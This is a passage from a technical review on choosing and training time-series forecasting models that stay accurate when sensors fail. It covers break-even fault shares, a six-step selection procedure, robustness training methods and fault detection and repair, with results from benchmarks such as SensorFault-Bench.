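|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Mean fourth power of the error | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Forecasts that miss by more than 1 | 5% | 0% |

Model A has the lower mean squared error, but a grid operator whose reserve covers errors of up to one standard deviation would run short in 5% of cases with model A and never with model B. Model B is also better if costs rise with the fourth power of the error, for example because small errors cost almost nothing and large ones damage equipment.

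Zhao and colleagues define worst-case risk as the expected error under the most harmful settings of a fault. This is closer to what such an operator needs, but it is still an average over windows, so a limit on the error of single forecasts requires the full distribution of errors. Windmann and colleagues also say that a deployment decision needs errors for each channel and forecast horizon, with limits that reflect the consequences of rare large misses.

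Timing can matter as much as size. If faults tend to strike when errors are expensive, each faulty forecast should count more. When errors during faults cost w times as much as the same errors at other times, the break-even share becomes

q* / (q* + w(1 − q*))

With w = 10, the 80% on Traffic falls to 29%, and the 26% on the turbine data to 3.4%. An anemometer that ices up during a winter peak in electricity demand could have this effect. The formula still assumes that, with working sensors, the forecasts made during faults would have been no harder than usual.

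### A selection procedure

Published benchmarks can narrow the list of candidates, but they don't contain a particular site's faults. Windmann and colleagues advise calibrating the simulated faults to the system's own records and then validating the models on recorded fault episodes. Combined with the break-even calculation, their advice leads to six steps:

1. List the faults in the maintenance log and the sensor records. For each one, note the channels, size, duration and season, and count the forecasts whose input it affected. A log contains only the faults that somebody noticed, so it helps to compare a few important sensors with a second instrument.
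2. Set the simulated faults to the recorded sizes. SensorFault-Bench has adjustable settings for the strongest fault, the share of faulty channels and the distribution of severity. Its gaps also need to reach the latest reading more often if real outages do. A calibrated test no longer gives scores comparable with the published ones.
3. Measure each candidate's clean error and its error under each fault separately. Include simple models, and several versions of each architecture if their clean validation errors are nearly equal.
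4. Discard every model that another one beats on clean data and under all the listed faults.
5. Discard models that break a hard limit. Then compare the average errors of the rest, using MSE_c plus the sum of q_p × G_p over all faults p, where q_p is the share of forecasts affected by fault p.
6. Test the remaining models on recorded fault episodes that played no part in step 2, and in which the target's own meter kept working.

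*The Impact of Sensor Faults on Condition Monitoring of a Hydraulic Actuator*, by Adams, DeCollo and colleagues, provides another open-source tool for step 2. The tool simulates drift, offsets, lost output, stuck values and two kinds of noise, with adjustable size and length.

Step 4 can remove models that look robust by relative degradation. On ETTh1, for example, DLinear's error in its worst scenario is lower than the GRU's error on clean data, so step 4 would remove the GRU unless faults improved its forecasts.

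The fault shares in step 5 will usually be rough estimates, so trying a low and a high value for each is enough. If the same model ranks first either way, better fault statistics would not change the decision.

### Choosing versions on faulted validation data

A project also has to choose among trained versions of the same architecture. Windmann and colleagues normally do this with clean validation data. As a check, they also selected versions by their worst-scenario error on validation data with simulated faults. They applied this second rule to seven robustness methods on each of four datasets, for a total of 28 searches.

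The rule led to a different choice in 18 of the 28 searches and changed 79 of the 136 trained variants in the comparison. These changes lowered the mean clean test error by about 0.001 on the Beijing data, 0.002 on the turbine data and ETTh1, and 0.006 on Traffic.

Some methods gained noticeably under the new rule. Training with random noise reduced worst-scenario degradation on the turbine data by 0.081, compared with 0.036 under the old rule. Training with simulated faults reduced it on Traffic by 0.065 instead of 0.025. On ETTh1, no method's average degradation changed by more than 0.007. Some results were worse, such as on the Beijing data, where random-noise training raised clean error by 0.036 instead of 0.026.

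The validation and test faults were of the same eight types, so these gains apply to an operator who has guessed the fault types correctly. An operator who calibrates to the wrong faults should expect smaller gains. Windmann and colleagues also did not change the selection of the unmodified models.

Adding spikes to the validation data could also help when choosing between unmodified models. On the Beijing data, some PatchTST versions had nearly equal clean errors, but the one selected on clean validation data was very sensitive to spikes. The break-even share between it and the runner-up is at most 1.3%. Validation with spikes would probably have shown the difference in sensitivity.

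### Training for robustness

Instead of switching to another architecture, a project can try to make the most accurate one less sensitive. Besides RevIN, which mostly made forecasts more sensitive to faults, Windmann and colleagues tested six methods. Four of them had useful effects:

- Adversarial training repeatedly shifts the training inputs in the direction that raises the model's error, within a set limit, and trains the model on the result.
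- Randomised training adds random noise to the training inputs.
- An ensemble combines the forecasts of several trained models.
- Fault augmentation trains on seven simulated faults that differ from the eight test scenarios, including growing drift, wrong gain, clipped readings and lost data packets.

The table shows the average change in clean error, followed by the change in worst-scenario fault-time error, for five architectures in the first training run.

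| Method | Beijing air quality | Penmanshiel turbine | ETTh1 | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | +0.004, −0.038 | −0.005, −0.026 | −0.005, −0.005 | −0.020, −0.016 |
| Randomised training | +0.026, −0.018 | −0.003, −0.016 | +0.009, +0.008 | −0.007, −0.003 |
| Ensemble | −0.009, −0.009 | −0.007, −0.016 | −0.005, −0.007 | −0.017, −0.037 |
| Fault augmentation | +0.005, −0.007 | −0.001, −0.008 | +0.003, +0.002 | −0.013, −0.026 |

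Adversarial training worked best on the Beijing and turbine data, where wrong values such as noise do the most damage. It lowered fault-time error there in all three training runs. On Traffic, where lost readings are the main problem, it lowered fault-time error in two runs but raised relative degradation in all three, because clean error fell by a larger proportion than fault-time error.

Randomised training also lowered fault-time error on the Beijing and turbine data in every run. However, it raised clean error on the Beijing data by at least 0.020 each time, and it made ETTh1 forecasts slightly worse with and without faults.

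Ensembles are the safest choice of the four. They lowered average clean error on every dataset in every run, and average fault-time error in 11 of 12 cases. The exception was PatchTST on the Beijing data, where the ensemble's worst-scenario error was 0.166 higher than the single model's. In another run, an ensemble lowered PatchTST's error on the same data by 0.695. An ensemble chosen on clean data can evidently remove or introduce a hidden weakness.

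Fault augmentation helped most on Traffic, but its average effect on the Beijing and turbine data changed sign between runs. The best single result was for PatchTST on Traffic in the first run, where augmentation lowered worst-scenario error from 0.759 to 0.681 and raised clean error by only 0.001. PatchTST then had a lower error than ModernTCN both with and without faults, so choosing between them no longer involved a trade-off. The same happened in the third run but not in the second.

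Average gains can mislead someone who has already chosen a model. On the Beijing data, adversarial training cut DLinear's worst-scenario error from 0.536 to 0.425 without raising its clean error. But it did not help the GRU, which was the best model there with or without it. The GRU's clean error rose by 0.008 to 0.016, and its worst-scenario error rose slightly in two of three runs.

The other two methods are less promising. Randomised smoothing, which combines forecasts from many noisy copies of the input, changed average fault-time error by at most 0.009 in any run. A training loss that gives less weight to large errors raised fault-time error on three of the four datasets in every run.

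*Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026), a related benchmark, finds a larger trade-off for robustness. It covers models that estimate a hard-to-measure quantity, such as tyre temperature, from other sensors. The researchers applied ten faults to one channel at a time on nine datasets and trained a transformer with three protective methods: adversarial training; input dropout, which hides whole sensors at random during training; and fault pretraining, which first teaches the network to reconstruct channels damaged by simulated faults.

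All three lowered the ratio of faulty to clean error, but they also raised clean error. The published averages imply the following changes relative to the unprotected transformer, measured in root mean squared error:

| Method | Ratio of faulty to clean error | Change in clean error | Change in average error under faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.72 | | |
| Adversarial training | 1.25 | +33% | −3% |
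| Input dropout | 1.48 | +27% | +10% |
| Fault pretraining | 1.27 | +20% | −11% |

Adversarial training had the best ratio but barely reduced error under faults compared with no protection. Input dropout increased error both with and without faults, so its better ratio is of no use here. Only fault pretraining clearly reduced error under faults, but it also raised clean error by 20%.

XGBoost and CatBoost, two ensembles of boosted decision trees, had the lowest average errors under faults without any protection. They are worth considering for a forecasting task, though the evidence doesn't show how well they would do. In the solar study by Chen and colleagues, LightGBM, which also uses boosted trees, was the most accurate model only until the weather forecasts became noisy. Every model Brandt and colleagues tested also became no better than a constant prediction under at least one fault setting.

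Adams and colleagues give weaker support for ensembles. They classified the condition of a hydraulic system with 17 sensors and put faults in the training data instead of the test data. As they corrupted more sensors, a random forest lost accuracy more slowly than a single decision tree. The type of fault also matters when choosing inputs. In their experiment, a constant offset quickly harmed classifiers based on each sensor's mean but did not affect those based on its variance.

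### Detecting and repairing faults first

Engineers may object that monitoring software should detect and repair faulty data before it reaches the forecaster. In the two-sensor example, detection could help a lot, because a system that knows which sensor has failed can use the other one alone. The average error during a fault is then 0.05, compared with 0.275 for equal weights and 0.419 for the weights that are best on clean data. If faults occur 10% of the time, detection cuts the overall error from 0.050 to 0.013.

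Repair can also preserve the advantage of a model that relies on many sensors. Shabanpour and colleagues designed a repair method and tested it with SOFTS, the forecaster that combines data from all the detectors in a road network. SOFTS turns each detector's history into a list of 512 numbers and pools these lists. When a detector stops reporting, the system normally fills in that detector's average reading, which distorts the pooled result and therefore every forecast.

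Their method, latent channel completion, instead predicts the failed detector's list of numbers from those of the working detectors. It learns to do this during training, when each detector has a 30% chance of being hidden. The table shows how much lower its error was than PatchTST's in four-hour forecasts. The last column shows how much its error rose when Shabanpour and colleagues withheld the list of failed detectors from the same trained model.

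| Network | All detectors working | Half dark | Rise in error without the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 43.1% | 42.0% | 33.4% |
| PEMS04 | 64.0% | 63.6% | 37.6% |
| PEMS08 | 40.2% | 49.0% | 31.1% |

With half the detectors out on PEMS03, ordinary SOFTS had fallen 7.4% behind PatchTST, so completion removed the misranking. SOFTS with completion also had 13.9% lower error on PEMS03, and 28.6% lower on PEMS04, than SOFTS using readings reconstructed by linear regression. With all detectors working, it was about as accurate as ordinary SOFTS.

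The PEMS08 result is odd. PatchTST's error doesn't change in this test, so the figures imply that the method's error was about 15% lower with half the detectors out than with all of them working. The method apparently doesn't make the best use of complete data on PEMS08. All these results are averages of only two training runs.

Completion helps less when an outage is short. It beat repeating the last reading by 47.0% when a detector was out for the whole window, but by only 9.4% when the detector failed for just the last quarter. Completion also helps little when the channels do little to help predict one another. On an electricity dataset, SOFTS's lead over PatchTST was only 4.4% with complete data, and completion made no measurable difference during outages. Shabanpour and colleagues suggest using the simpler model in such cases.

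Brandt and colleagues also report a small loss of accuracy when a reliable detector identifies the faulty channel and the system replaces it with its training mean. The error of the model trained with input dropout then rose by only 3.4% on average, the smallest increase of any model on every dataset. But its clean error was 27% higher than the unprotected transformer's, so mean replacement would have to raise the unprotected model's error by more than 31% before the two models had equal error.

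Other systems switch models instead of repairing the input. Windmann and colleagues mention forecasters that abstain or switch to a fallback when they are uncertain. With perfect detection, a Traffic operator could use PatchTST normally and ModernTCN during outages. This would lower the error by 0.031 during MissingData faults, but by only 0.003 on average if 10% of forecasts had these faults. Better gap filling might reduce the error more. Most gaps in SensorFault-Bench end before the forecast begins, so a system could interpolate between the readings on either side instead of repeating the last one.

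This depends on knowing which readings are wrong. Shabanpour and colleagues assume that a failed detector stops transmitting, which is easy to notice, but a stuck sensor keeps transmitting plausible values. Windmann and colleagues point out that a mask for missing data would mark a gap but not a frozen reading, unless a separate fault detector had flagged it.

Such a detector has to distinguish a frozen sensor from a quiet process. Hours of identical readings are suspicious from an anemometer but normal from a rain gauge in dry weather. If the detector waits for 12 identical hourly readings before raising an alarm, forecasts made in the meantime use the frozen value. A shorter wait causes more false alarms, which can also increase forecast error. In the two-sensor example, wrongly discarding the better sensor raises the error from 0.009 to 0.09. A small constant offset is even harder to detect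 because the readings still vary normally.

Imperfect detection still changes which model to choose. Suppose the two sensors are faulty 10% of the time, which is the break-even share, and a detector with no false alarms catches four of every five faults. The weights that are best on clean data then have an average error of 0.020, against 0.032 for equal weights. Repairing the detected faults therefore favours the weights that are best on clean data, and the share to compare with the break-even is the share of time with undetected faults, here 2%.
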